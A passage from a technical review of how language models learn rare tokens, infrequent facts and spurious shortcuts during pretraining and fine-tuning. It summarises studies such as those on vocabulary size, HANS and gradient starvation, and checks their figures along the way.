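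Parashar and colleagues used this pattern to improve fine-tuning. Their method trains on tokens the model predicts easily when most of the text is masked and on difficult ones when most of it is visible. It scored 36.6 percent on a set of mathematical problems, compared with 32.6 percent for 20 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, which used the same amount of computation. The method selects tokens by the model's confidence, not by their frequency, so the result supports matching a token's difficulty to the amount of visible text but doesn't show that training on rare tokens helps.

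### Larger vocabularies and the average loss

Comparing models on the same words in the same text gives clearer evidence of a real loss for rare words. The words are equally predictable for all the models, so any difference comes from the models.

Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, made such a comparison by enlarging the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens while keeping the training text the same. When a tokenizer split a word, they added up the losses on its pieces, which makes losses comparable across vocabularies. The table shows how the losses changed between the smallest and the largest vocabulary. Parameter counts exclude embeddings.

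| Model and training text | 2,500 most common words | 20,000 rarest words | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 4.07 → 3.98 | 11.18 → 13.40 | 3.18 → 3.14 |
| 85 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | 3.85 → 3.74 | 10.20 → 11.79 | 2.99 → 2.94 |
| 450 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 3.77 → 3.68 | 9.69 → 12.76 | 2.99 → 2.89 |

(The figures for common words exceed the overall loss, apparently because they count each of the 2,500 words equally, while the overall loss gives more weight to the most common.)

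In the first row, the probability of the rarest words fell by a factor of about nine. A likely reason is that a small vocabulary splits a rare word into pieces that also occur in other words, so the model has many examples of each piece. In a large vocabulary, the same word may be a single token with few examples of its own. The drop was smaller with three times as much text, which fits this explanation.

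Chung and Kim claim that larger vocabularies help almost entirely by improving predictions of the most common words. This can be checked because the paper also reports the share of the total loss that comes from the top 2,500 words. For the small model trained on 30 billion tokens, this share fell from 77.6 to 74.2 percent as the vocabulary grew, so the common words' contribution to the total loss fell by about 0.14, while that of all other words rose by about 0.09. For the 450-million-parameter model, the changes were about −0.21 and +0.10. The common words therefore account for more than the whole improvement, and worse predictions of other words cancel about half of their gain or more.

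It is less clear that the more uneven token frequencies cause the improvement, because a larger vocabulary also makes the text simpler, meaning that it can be compressed into less space. Chung and Kim estimate that the compressed size of a 46-billion-byte collection falls from 10.7 to 10.2 billion bytes. SuperBPE, a variant of byte-pair encoding whose tokens can span several words, simplifies the text further while making token frequencies less uneven. With a vocabulary of 200,000, its best version averaged 43.8 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 39.8 percent for ordinary byte-pair encoding, so the gain does not require more uneven frequencies.

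A larger vocabulary also needs more parameters. When Chung and Kim doubled the vocabulary to 49,000 but shrank the rest of the model to keep the total size about the same, the overall loss rose from 3.18 to 3.56.

These results show that a model can improve on average while getting much worse at rare words. This may be a good trade if people use the model on text similar to its training data. The 2,500 most common words in Chung and Kim's training data make up 72 to 78 percent of the text in several benchmarks, and larger vocabularies improved average benchmark accuracy too. It is a worse trade where rare words, such as names or technical terms, matter most. Chung and Kim suggest this is why other researchers found that uneven token frequencies harm machine translation, where a few mistranslated rare words can sharply lower the score. This trade-off doesn't show up in the average loss, so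 anyone who cares about rare words has to measure performance on them separately.

Making a model larger can lower the loss on common words without raising it on rare ones. Between the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, the loss on common words fell from 3.01 to 2.55 and the loss on rare words from 4.99 to 4.93. The OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern. Chung and Kim conclude that larger models mainly improve on common words, but this doesn't hold between the smallest Pythia model in the comparison, with 160 million parameters, and the 1-billion-parameter version. The overall loss fell from 4.32 to 2.51 between those two, and the reported shares imply that about four fifths of this improvement came from words outside the 2,500 most common.

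### Copying rare words

Copying tests whether a model can handle a rare token when the text contains all the information it needs. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. Components called induction heads do this by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. If the tokens are random words, their meaning doesn't matter, so a lower score on rare words suggests a problem in how the model represents or processes those words.

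Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that Niu and colleagues (2025) found such a drop for rare tokens. For the 2026 paper, they tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on single-token words from several frequency bands. They used only lowercase words and matched the bands for word length, because rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalized. The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9 percent of the time.

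The researchers then tested whether a model uses different parts for rare and common words. For each band, they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that is enough to do the task. Their method removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal changes the output noticeably. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger.

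However, connections found for only one band also helped with words from the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between bands gave further evidence that the circuits worked in the same way. Repeating the search produced different circuits even within a single band, so much of the apparent specialization came from the search method.

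To check that their tests could detect real differences, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, where the model had to copy from the text after one cue and recall a memorized pair after another. They first confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and their tests then detected the difference. On another language task, subject-verb agreement, the results for rare and common nouns again suggested a shared mechanism.

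These results cover only moderately rare words. The four bands in the main comparison span a factor of about 150 in frequency, far less than the factor of a million in the TIDE example. The researchers left the rarest band out of that comparison because it had only 97 suitable words. They also didn't look for differences within individual components. Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that neurons involved in processing rare tokens were scattered throughout Pythia and GPT-2 rather than grouped in a separate module.

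### Facts that rarely appear in the training data

A fact can be rare even if every word in it is common. Learning it depends on how often the subject and the answer, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", occur together. Ranking these pairs by frequency can give a very different result from ranking individual tokens.

Older studies found that language models do worse on rare material. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) showed that models were more accurate at arithmetic with numbers common in their training data, and Kandpal and colleagues (2023) reported that models have difficulty learning facts that rarely appear in their training data. Newer studies support the link with frequency and have begun to examine what happens inside the model.

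Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. In some cases, a single linear formula can approximate how a model gets from the subject to the answer:

answer vector ≈ W · subject vector + b,

with the same matrix W and vector b for every subject in the relation. To test a formula, the researchers used it to change the model's representation of one subject so that the model should give another subject's answer. For example, the model might then say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They scored each relation by how often this worked.

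They then counted how often each subject and answer appeared in the same training sequence, searching about 2 trillion tokens for the OLMo models. The scores correlated more strongly with these joint counts (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59). Relations generally scored above 0.9 once their pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. A pair that occurs 1,000 times in 2 trillion tokens appears about once every 2 billion tokens.

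The frequency threshold didn't depend on the stage of training. Relations whose pairs were common enough already had good linear formulas after 41 billion tokens, the earliest checkpoint in the study. This suggests that a model can learn a fact late simply because it takes longer to see enough examples of it.

The threshold is an average over a whole relation, so it doesn't mean a model must see each fact 1,000 times to know it. Some relations below the threshold also had good linear formulas, and a model may recall a fact without one. But the quality of the formulas correlated strongly with how accurately the models recalled the facts, which is consistent with the older findings.

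OLMo-7B has a lower threshold than OLMo-1B, which suggests that larger models need fewer examples, although Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish this. All three are small by current standards, so the thresholds may not apply to today's largest models. A system that searches for documents before answering can also use facts that its model never learned well.

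## Evidence that fine-tuned models learn shortcuts first

Fine-tuned models often, but not always, learn a shortcut before the feature they are supposed to use. The order depends on how common the shortcut is in the training data, how well it predicts the label, and how easily the model can extract it from its internal representations. Du and colleagues tested this order on MNLI, but their design makes the result hard to interpret. Experiments on reading comprehension give better evidence.

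### Changing the order of the training examples

Du and colleagues gave every MNLI training example a shortcut score that combines their attribution test with a comparison of two checkpoints. They split the training set by score into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half, each with about 196,000 examples. They then trained BERT for one epoch, with either the high-scoring or the low-scoring half first, and measured loss and accuracy on the validation set ten times.

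When the high-scoring half came first, accuracy rose and loss fell over the first five measurements. Once the model moved on to the low-scoring half, loss rose and accuracy fell. The researchers concluded that when examples are shuffled, as in normal training, models learn those with strong shortcuts first.

However, BERT itself did not change during this experiment, which lasted one epoch. Du and colleagues froze its weights for the first epoch to protect them from the randomly initialized layers on top, so only the LSTM and the layers above it were learning. The result shows which examples help a new classifier trained on fixed BERT vectors, but in ordinary fine-tuning BERT's own weights change from the first step.

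The conclusion is also partly built into the shortcut score. An example scores higher if the model gives it the same label, with similar attributions, after the first epoch and at the end of training. If the label changes, this part of the score is zero. Examples that the model learned late are therefore likely to land in the low-scoring half, so we would expect the model to learn the other half quickly.

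An easy example may also get a stable prediction without any shortcut. The low-scoring half probably contains more ambiguous and mislabeled pairs, which alone could explain why training on it raised the loss. Because the validation set has the same shortcuts as the training set, rising accuracy doesn't show whether the model was learning the shortcuts or the task. Ten measurements on HANS or the MNLI hard subset would have been more informative.

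### Questions with and without a shortcut

*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of these problems by using two versions of each question. The model reads a passage and marks the words that answer the question. In one example, the challenging version requires the model to recognize that "named the most influential music girl" and "rated as the most powerful female musician" both describe Beyoncé, because the passage also mentions another person, Lisa. The shortcut version omits the sentence about Lisa. Since the question starts with "who" and only one person is left, the model can answer without understanding either description.

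This dataset has 6,306 pairs of questions for training and 766 for testing. A slightly larger dataset uses word overlap as the shortcut. Its shortcut passages contain both a sentence that repeats most of the question's words and a paraphrase of that sentence, while its challenging passages contain only the paraphrase. The researchers made the paraphrases by machine translation from English to German to Chinese and back to English. They checked 80 questions by hand and found 76 answerable. Among the answerable questions, 30 of the 36 challenging ones required recognizing a paraphrase, and 36 of the 40 shortcut ones could be answered with the shortcut alone.

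To compare how hard the two versions are to learn, Lai and colleagues trained BERT separately on 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each. They measured F1, a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The table gives the results for the dataset with question words.

| | Shortcut version | Challenging version |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps to reach an F1 of 90% | 250 | 350 |
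| Hidden units needed for an F1 of 91% | 96 | 384 |

For the second row, the researchers hid some of the 768 units in BERT's last layer from the component that picks the answer, and trained for 400 steps. With six questions per batch, 250 steps is about one and a half passes through the data and 350 steps is about two. The shortcut was thus faster to learn, but not by much.

These scores are for BERT's training questions, so some of the improvement may be memorization. The shortcut passages in this dataset are also shorter, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. But Lai and colleagues found the same pattern with the word-overlap shortcut. In that dataset, the shortcut passages are longer than the challenging ones, although they contain the answer twice.

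### Training on a mixture

Lai and colleagues trained BERT and BiDAF, an older network with 5 million parameters, on mixtures in which 10 or 90 percent of the questions had a shortcut, and tracked their scores on test questions with and without one. They used mixtures because a skill that takes fewer steps to learn on its own may not be learned first when a model trains on both kinds of question.

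In every setting, F1 at first rose much faster on shortcut questions than on challenging ones. With the question-word shortcut, BiDAF's score on shortcut questions climbed quickly during the first 300 steps. When 90 percent of the training questions had the shortcut, its score on challenging questions stayed roughly level for the next 800 steps, while its score on shortcut questions stayed around 85 percent. When only 10 percent had it, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and later shrank to 24. BERT, trained on the word-overlap dataset with 10 percent shortcut questions, answered the shortcut version of one question correctly by step 380 but the challenging version only at step 630.

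In the question-word dataset, the shortcut also helps with challenging questions, which may explain why models learned it first even though only a tenth of the training questions had it. If a passage names two people, a model that picks one at random will answer half of the "who" questions correctly. The same model will answer every shortcut question correctly, so a gap in accuracy between the two kinds of question can appear even if the model never trained on a shortcut question. BERT and BiDAF showed a wide gap after training on challenging questions alone.

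To check that the models weren't just doing better on easier questions, Lai and colleagues randomly replaced the names, dates and places in the passages. In the challenging version, the answer to a "who" question could now be "America", so the question word no longer helped. After training on only challenging questions, both models did about equally well on the two versions. More shortcut questions in training still widened the gap between the versions, and the learning curves followed the same trend as before. This control is the best reason to believe that the models were learning the shortcut first.

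The share of shortcut questions also affected the models' final performance. On the original question-word dataset, BiDAF reached an F1 of 69 percent on challenging questions when it trained on those alone, but only 55 percent when 90 percent of its training questions had the shortcut. Lai and colleagues attribute the drop to the shortcut. But the training set stayed the same size, so the second model also trained on only a tenth as many challenging questions. Training a model on that tenth alone would have shown how much of the drop came from having fewer challenging questions. Whether longer fine-tuning or more minority examples would close the gap is a separate question.

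### What decides the order

In the simple word classifier described earlier, gradient descent first learned words that were both frequent and associated with a label. A similar calculation can also include ease of extraction. Suppose that there are two labels, +1 and −1, and that a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. All weights start at zero. A feature is present in a share q of the examples, where its value is +a or −a, and its sign matches the label with probability ρ. In all other examples its value is 0. After one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the feature's contribution to the output, in examples that contain it, is proportional to

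q · (2ρ − 1) · a².

The first two factors are again frequency and predictive value. The new factor, the size a, stands for how easily the classifier can extract the feature, because a feature with large values needs only a small weight to have an effect.

Suppose the intended feature is present in every example and always right. A shortcut that is present in 10 percent of the examples, and right in 80 percent of those, has q · (2ρ − 1) = 0.06. The model learns this shortcut first only if its a is more than about four times the intended feature's. If the shortcut is present in every example and right 90 percent of the time, its a needs to be only about 12 percent larger.

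Under sign descent, the size of the first step again does not depend on frequency or predictive value, only on a. In real networks, the features also change during training, and no single number measures how easy they are to extract.

Proofs for more realistic networks are recent. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that popular methods for correcting shortcuts assume that models learn them faster, and that this assumption had lacked theoretical support. It proves the assumption for one case, in which a network must learn an XOR function (roughly, whether two inputs differ) while a shortcut is available. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that another simplified model learns the shortcut faster at first, but only under a condition it calls simplicity bias.

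*Complexity Matters* (2024) provides experimental support for such conditions. It varied the complexity of a shortcut separately from its correlation with the label. The shortcut's gradient could exceed the intended feature's only when the correlation was above a threshold. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), which used similar artificial data, networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple shortcut, while those trained with Adam made more use of the complex intended feature.

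### What pretraining makes easy to extract

BERT's failure on HANS is puzzling because its representations already contain many features before fine-tuning. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that earlier researchers could recover who did what to whom from these representations with more than 90 percent accuracy. This should be enough to distinguish sentences that use the same words in different roles. The training data also contained evidence against the overlap shortcut, since about 10 percent of the MNLI training pairs with word overlap were not entailments.

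Lovering and colleagues proposed that a model may use an easily extracted feature even when a more reliable but harder-to-extract one is present. They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's values to someone who already has the inputs. They calculated it by training a classifier on longer and longer parts of a dataset and adding up its losses on each new part. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low MDL.

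They first tested this on an artificial task in which a small network read sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. Each of the original 200,000 training examples contained both the shortcut and the intended feature, or neither. They then replaced up to half of these with minority examples, which contained the shortcut but not the intended feature.

When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect as the shortcut, the network made no errors once 0.1 percent of the examples (200) were minority examples. In another version, the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers were the same, and its MDL was about 1,000 times that of the shortcut. The network then kept following the shortcut even when minority examples made up a large part of the training set.

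Next, they fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences are grammatical, using 20 pairs of an intended feature and a shortcut. In one pair, the verb had to agree with its subject, but the grammatical sentences in training also tended to begin with certain words, such as "often". For each pair, they found the smallest share of minority examples at which the model became nearly perfect (an F-score above 0.99), then correlated this share with the MDL of the shortcut divided by that of the intended feature.

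| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The easier the intended feature was to extract compared with the shortcut, the fewer minority examples the models needed. When the intended feature was the easier one, the models could learn to use it without any minority examples, even though the shortcut predicted the label perfectly in training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended this idea to fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

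Lovering and colleagues measured which features the models relied on after fine-tuning, not the order in which the models learned them. But MDL largely reflects how fast a model learns a feature in isolation, so their results link fast learning to later reliance. They did not change extractability directly, and they say they have not shown that it causes the reliance.

### Separating ease from predictive value

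In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) directly changed how easy a shortcut was to extract. They generated each example from two numbers, an intended feature that gave the right label 90 percent of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often than that. They multiplied each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and added the results to get the network's input. They made the shortcut easier to extract by magnifying it.

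A good classifier should make some use of any feature that helps predict the label, so the researchers defined bias as reliance beyond that of the best possible classifier. When both features were right 90 percent of the time, networks preferred the magnified one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large, they relied on it too much even though it was right only 85 percent of the time. The bias grew with the number of layers, while linear models showed little of it.

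Their theory for a simplified two-layer network gives a rule for the trade-off. If the shortcut is magnified by a factor r relative to the intended feature, the network is biased towards it when

r > μ(intended) / μ(shortcut),

where μ is the distance of a feature's average value from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has a μ of 1.28. For a shortcut that is right 85 percent of the time, μ is 1.04, so r has to exceed 1.24. For one that is right 60 percent of the time, r has to exceed about 5. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and its derivation uses several approximations.

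The toy calculation, in which a linear classifier learns a magnified feature first, describes the first step of training. Hermann and colleagues measured reliance after training, so the small bias of linear models does not contradict the calculation. A linear model can start with the shortcut and still end up giving both features the right weight. Final reliance on a feature is therefore weak evidence about when the model learned it.

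Image classifiers showed the same preference. A network that had to classify pictures of a circle and a square relied too much on the larger shape, even when its color predicted the label less well. Shrinking the background in photographs of birds, or removing its color, made the network better at recognizing birds in front of misleading backgrounds. None of these experiments used text, where it is less obvious what magnifying a feature would mean. Repeating a cue several times in a passage might be the closest equivalent.

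### Shortcuts that come later

If ease of extraction matters this much, a model should learn a shortcut later than the intended feature when the shortcut is harder to extract. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports such a case. The researchers constructed two shortcut labels for the same kind of bird photographs. Early in training, the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly. A method that looks for shortcuts only among the features a model learns first would miss the slower one.

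The amount of training data can also determine which feature a model uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between how simple a rule is and how well it predicts the data. A simple shortcut gives the better trade-off when there are few examples, but with more examples the gain in prediction can justify a more complex rule. The model becomes more robust if that rule is the intended one. But the rule may instead be a complex shortcut that is unreliable elsewhere, in which case limiting the data helps. Networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly artificial benchmark, though the experiments varied the size of the dataset and not the length of training.

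### How far this applies to current models

Most experiments on text used BERT or similarly small models. Current language models are usually decoders, which predict the next token, and are trained on far more text. GPT-2 was the only decoder Lovering and colleagues tested, and it had the weakest correlation between extractability and the need for minority examples.

Larger decoders still show signs of relying on shortcuts. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in the condition labeled "Prompt", got 98.9 percent of the entailment pairs in HANS right but only 42.3 percent of the non-entailment pairs. The model thus often followed the overlap shortcut.

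*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of fine-tuning on mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents. The researchers planted misleading patterns in 10 or 90 percent of the training data. The models often, but not always, did worse when more of the data contained these patterns, and no method was best across all tasks. Both these results and the HANS result come from trained models, so they show how much the models use shortcuts but not when they learned them.

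Two other studies looked more closely at what fine-tuning changes:

- *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) ranked a model's internal features by importance at successive checkpoints. During supervised fine-tuning, the ranking changed little from one checkpoint to the next, and some features stayed in the top 50 throughout. During reinforcement learning it changed much more. An early, stable ranking is what one would expect if shortcuts form early and persist, but the study did not separate shortcuts from useful features.
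- Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and split the difference into directions, ranked by strength. Removing the weakest directions reduced the accuracy gap due to shortcuts by up to a factor of five on one dataset, at a cost of less than two points of accuracy. They tested three instruction-tuned models and call the evidence preliminary. This tail has nothing to do with rare words, and a weak direction could form at any point in training.

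*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) builds on the idea that models learn easy features early. It describes training a small model for about a third of an epoch, then sorting examples into easy and difficult ones by their loss. Because this method defines easy examples by their early loss, it is circular in the same way as the shortcut score of Du and colleagues and cannot test whether models learn shortcuts first.

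More pretraining could reduce a shortcut's head start by making the intended feature easier to extract. In question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found that models with more parameters and more pretraining data generally relied less on shortcuts, with some exceptions. T0, which followed instructions without being fine-tuned on the task, relied on shortcuts more than the fine-tuned models did.

The step counts from BERT are therefore weak evidence about a current decoder, and even the order of learning could differ. If a model can already compare two sentences accurately before fine-tuning, it may not learn to rely on word overlap first. To find out, researchers could fine-tune a decoder on paired questions like those of Lai and colleagues and test it on both versions every few steps, starting before the first update.

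## Whether an early shortcut prevents later learning

A model that learns a shortcut first may still learn the intended feature later, in which case someone can wait until the end of training to correct the shortcut. But if the shortcut keeps the model from ever learning the intended feature, they have to act early, because a late correction would have no learned feature to draw on. Bihani and Rayz wrote that early shortcuts impede later learning, whereas Du and colleagues thought that models later learn the features in the tail. In most experiments, the shortcut delayed learning of the intended feature but didn't prevent it, as long as the training data contained enough minority examples and training went on long enough.

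### How solved examples lose their influence

When a classifier with two labels gives the correct label a probability of p, the cross-entropy loss on that example falls at a rate of 1 − p as the score for the correct label rises. This rate determines how strongly the example affects the weights. It is 0.5 when p = 0.5, but only 0.01 when p = 0.99. The model therefore learns almost nothing else from examples that a shortcut solves with high confidence, as with the memorized pairs in the study by Musat and colleagues.

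Suppose that 95 percent of the training examples fit the shortcut and the model has reached p = 0.99 on them. The other 5 percent are minority examples, on which p is 0.1. Averaged over the whole dataset, the pulls are:

- examples that fit the shortcut: 0.95 · (1 − 0.99) = 0.0095
- minority examples: 0.05 · (1 − 0.1) = 0.045

The minority examples now pull almost five times as hard as all the others together. The two groups pull the shortcut's weight in opposite directions, so training has begun to weaken the shortcut. Both groups pull the intended feature's weight in the same direction, with a combined strength of 0.0545, about a ninth of the 0.5 at the start of training, when p was 0.5 everywhere. Without any minority examples, the total pull would be 0.01, and it would strengthen the shortcut further.

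*Complexity Matters* gives a formula for this slowdown. Suppose the shortcut is right in a share λ of the examples and the intended feature is always right. A network that has learned only the shortcut gets the lowest loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of λ. The pull towards the intended feature is then λ(1 − λ) from the examples that fit the shortcut and the same amount from the minority examples, for a total of 2λ(1 − λ). Without the shortcut it would be 0.5, so the shortcut multiplies it by 4λ(1 − λ).

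| How often the shortcut is right | Remaining pull towards the intended feature |
|---|---|
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 0 |

The pull toward the intended feature reaches zero only if the shortcut is always right. In the paper's experiments with artificial data, a small network trained with SGD eventually learned the intended feature perfectly even when the shortcut was right 99 percent of the time. Training time hardly changed with the shortcut's reliability up to a threshold, but rose sharply above it. Even shortcuts almost as complex as the intended feature delayed learning.

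These networks received new examples throughout training. When the researchers limited the dataset, the networks that learned the intended feature more slowly also performed worse overall. A delay can therefore lead to lasting worse performance if the data run out before the network catches up.

### Gradient starvation

The name for this mechanism comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analysed a network learning from two useful features, one present in every example of a class and the other in only some. The frequent feature raises the network's confidence, which shrinks the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns that feature more slowly. Frequency here means how many examples of a class contain a feature, not how often a word occurs in a text.

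Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made a stronger claim, which covers the result of training as well as its speed. They say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the point where the loss is lowest. A feature's strength depends on how large its values are and how many examples contain it. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one if both help determine the output for the same examples. The proof covers two labels and very wide networks whose behaviour is nearly linear, trained with weight decay. Starvation makes the response to the weaker feature smaller than it would otherwise be, but the response can still be usable.

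They illustrated the effect with two crescents of points, one for each class. In one version, no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. They then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes. The network now learned a nearly straight boundary that used only the horizontal position and passed very close to some of the points. Training for longer, using Adam, adding dropout or changing the network design did not change this.

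The small shift matters because it removed the points that contradicted the straight-line rule. While those points were on the wrong side, their loss stayed high and kept pushing the network towards a curve. They had the same role as minority examples.

Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs. The penalty discourages the network from becoming extremely confident. Examples it can already classify using one feature then keep contributing to the gradient, so it can still learn other features. The researchers tested the method on telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 0.85 percent of the training images showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 40 to 83 percent, while average accuracy fell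 from 94.6 to 91.6 percent. For this task they used a modified penalty with four settings to tune. Their experiments did not include text.

### Longer fine-tuning on MNLI

Tu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from language models. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with Adam for 20 epochs and tested it after each one. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, which is roughly when researchers usually stop. Accuracy on HANS, where the overlap shortcut fails for half of the pairs, kept rising until about the tenth. The final HANS accuracy averaged 62.5 percent across five runs, compared with 53.8 percent in earlier work with shorter training.

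The losses on different training examples explain the difference. Tu and colleagues separately tracked the loss on non-entailment pairs in which at least 80 percent of the words in the hypothesis also occurred in the premise. The loss on these minority examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than the average loss took. Accuracy on similar validation pairs also rose until about epoch 10, so the model was not just memorizing the training examples.

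To test whether the minority examples caused the improvement on HANS, the researchers removed them from the training data, starting with those with the most overlap. After they removed 6.4 percent of the training set, or about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs had no such effect. This experiment changes only the data, so it is good evidence that the models learned to overcome the shortcut from these examples and had not simply acquired the ability in pretraining.

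BERT's learning also depended on the kind of minority examples in its training data. MNLI contains 727 non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. In 85 percent of them, the words of the hypothesis come from different parts of the premise, and BERT reached 75.8 percent accuracy on HANS pairs of that kind. Its accuracy was only 52.7 percent, even after the longer training, on pairs in which the hypothesis repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise.

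Someone who stops fine-tuning when in-distribution accuracy levels off will therefore often stop too soon. Stopping when the validation loss is lowest could be even worse. Tu and colleagues saw this loss rise during later epochs while average accuracy stayed about the same and accuracy on minority examples improved. A small validation set of minority examples would be a better guide, but building one requires knowing what the shortcut is.

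Longer training is not always enough. Tu and colleagues also trained BERT to recognize whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They tested it on PAWS, a dataset of pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The shortcut is to treat questions with the same words as paraphrases. Accuracy on PAWS rose during training too, but BERT ended at 36.1 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

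The Quora training data contain 247 pairs that use identical words but are not paraphrases, and learning to tell such pairs from paraphrases is hard. Models trained directly on about 12,000 PAWS pairs improved slowly and reached only about 90 percent accuracy. Models trained on the same number of HANS pairs all quickly reached 100 percent. HANS sentences come from a few templates and are, on average, less than half as long as PAWS sentences.

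Additional training on related datasets raised BERT's PAWS score to 45.9 percent. Most of this gain depended on the few minority examples in the Quora data. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 of them, the score fell to 38.2 percent, whereas removing 228 random pairs left it at 44.3 percent.

### Features that a model has but does not use

A model that follows a shortcut may already represent the intended feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing a trained network's last layer, which turns internal features into label scores, and keeping the rest fixed. They trained the new layer on a small dataset in which all combinations of label and shortcut were equally common. The new layer can only reweight features that the network already computes.

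The table shows their results for BERT on MNLI and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the model has to classify as toxic or not. The shortcut in MNLI is the presence of negation words, and in CivilComments it is the mention of demographic groups such as women or Muslims. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the model handles worst. Group DRO, the strongest comparison method on MNLI, trains the whole network with extra weight on the group with the highest loss. It requires knowing the group of every training example.

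| | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| New last layer | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

On MNLI, a new last layer achieved about three quarters of group DRO's improvement and lowered average accuracy by less than one point. On CivilComments, it did as well as group DRO but lowered average accuracy by almost five points.

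Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then asked whether methods such as group DRO produce better features or only a better last layer. They gave networks trained by several methods the same kind of new last layer. With these new layers, no method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets, which again included MNLI and CivilComments. The best group DRO networks gained nothing from a new last layer on most of the datasets. Most of these methods' advantage therefore came from how the last layer weighted the features.

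However, finding a feature in a trained network does not show that the network learned it during fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues studied photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A network fine-tuned without any birds on the wrong background got only 38.4 percent right in the worst group, but 94 percent once the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. This is weaker evidence against blocking than it seems, because the network had already been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Izmailov and colleagues found that a network with only this pretraining reached 88.2 percent with a new last layer, compared with 92.9 percent after fine-tuning on the birds, so it had most of the features it needed before it was trained on data containing the shortcut.

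Izmailov and colleagues found that pretraining was crucial for BERT on MNLI, too. Their results on the other image datasets are more informative about fine-tuning. In every network they tested on those datasets, the intended features became easier to recover after ordinary training on data with the shortcut, so the shortcut did not prevent this learning, though it may have slowed it.

They also found that the length of training had little effect on the results with a new last layer. This need not conflict with the finding that longer fine-tuning improves results on HANS, because more epochs can help a model make better use of features that a new last layer could already have recovered. The two studies also concern different shortcuts in MNLI, negation and word overlap.

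In some other models, trained with group DRO or methods that give rare groups or classes more weight, worst-group accuracy on several datasets peaked and then declined as training continued. Training a new last layer could restore much of the lost accuracy. One possible reason for the decline is that the network had memorized the minority examples by then. Once memorized, these examples have p close to 1 and a pull close to zero, however much weight the method gives them. It is therefore better to choose a checkpoint by its accuracy on minority examples, which for ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI means training longer than usual.

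### Why the balance of the data matters

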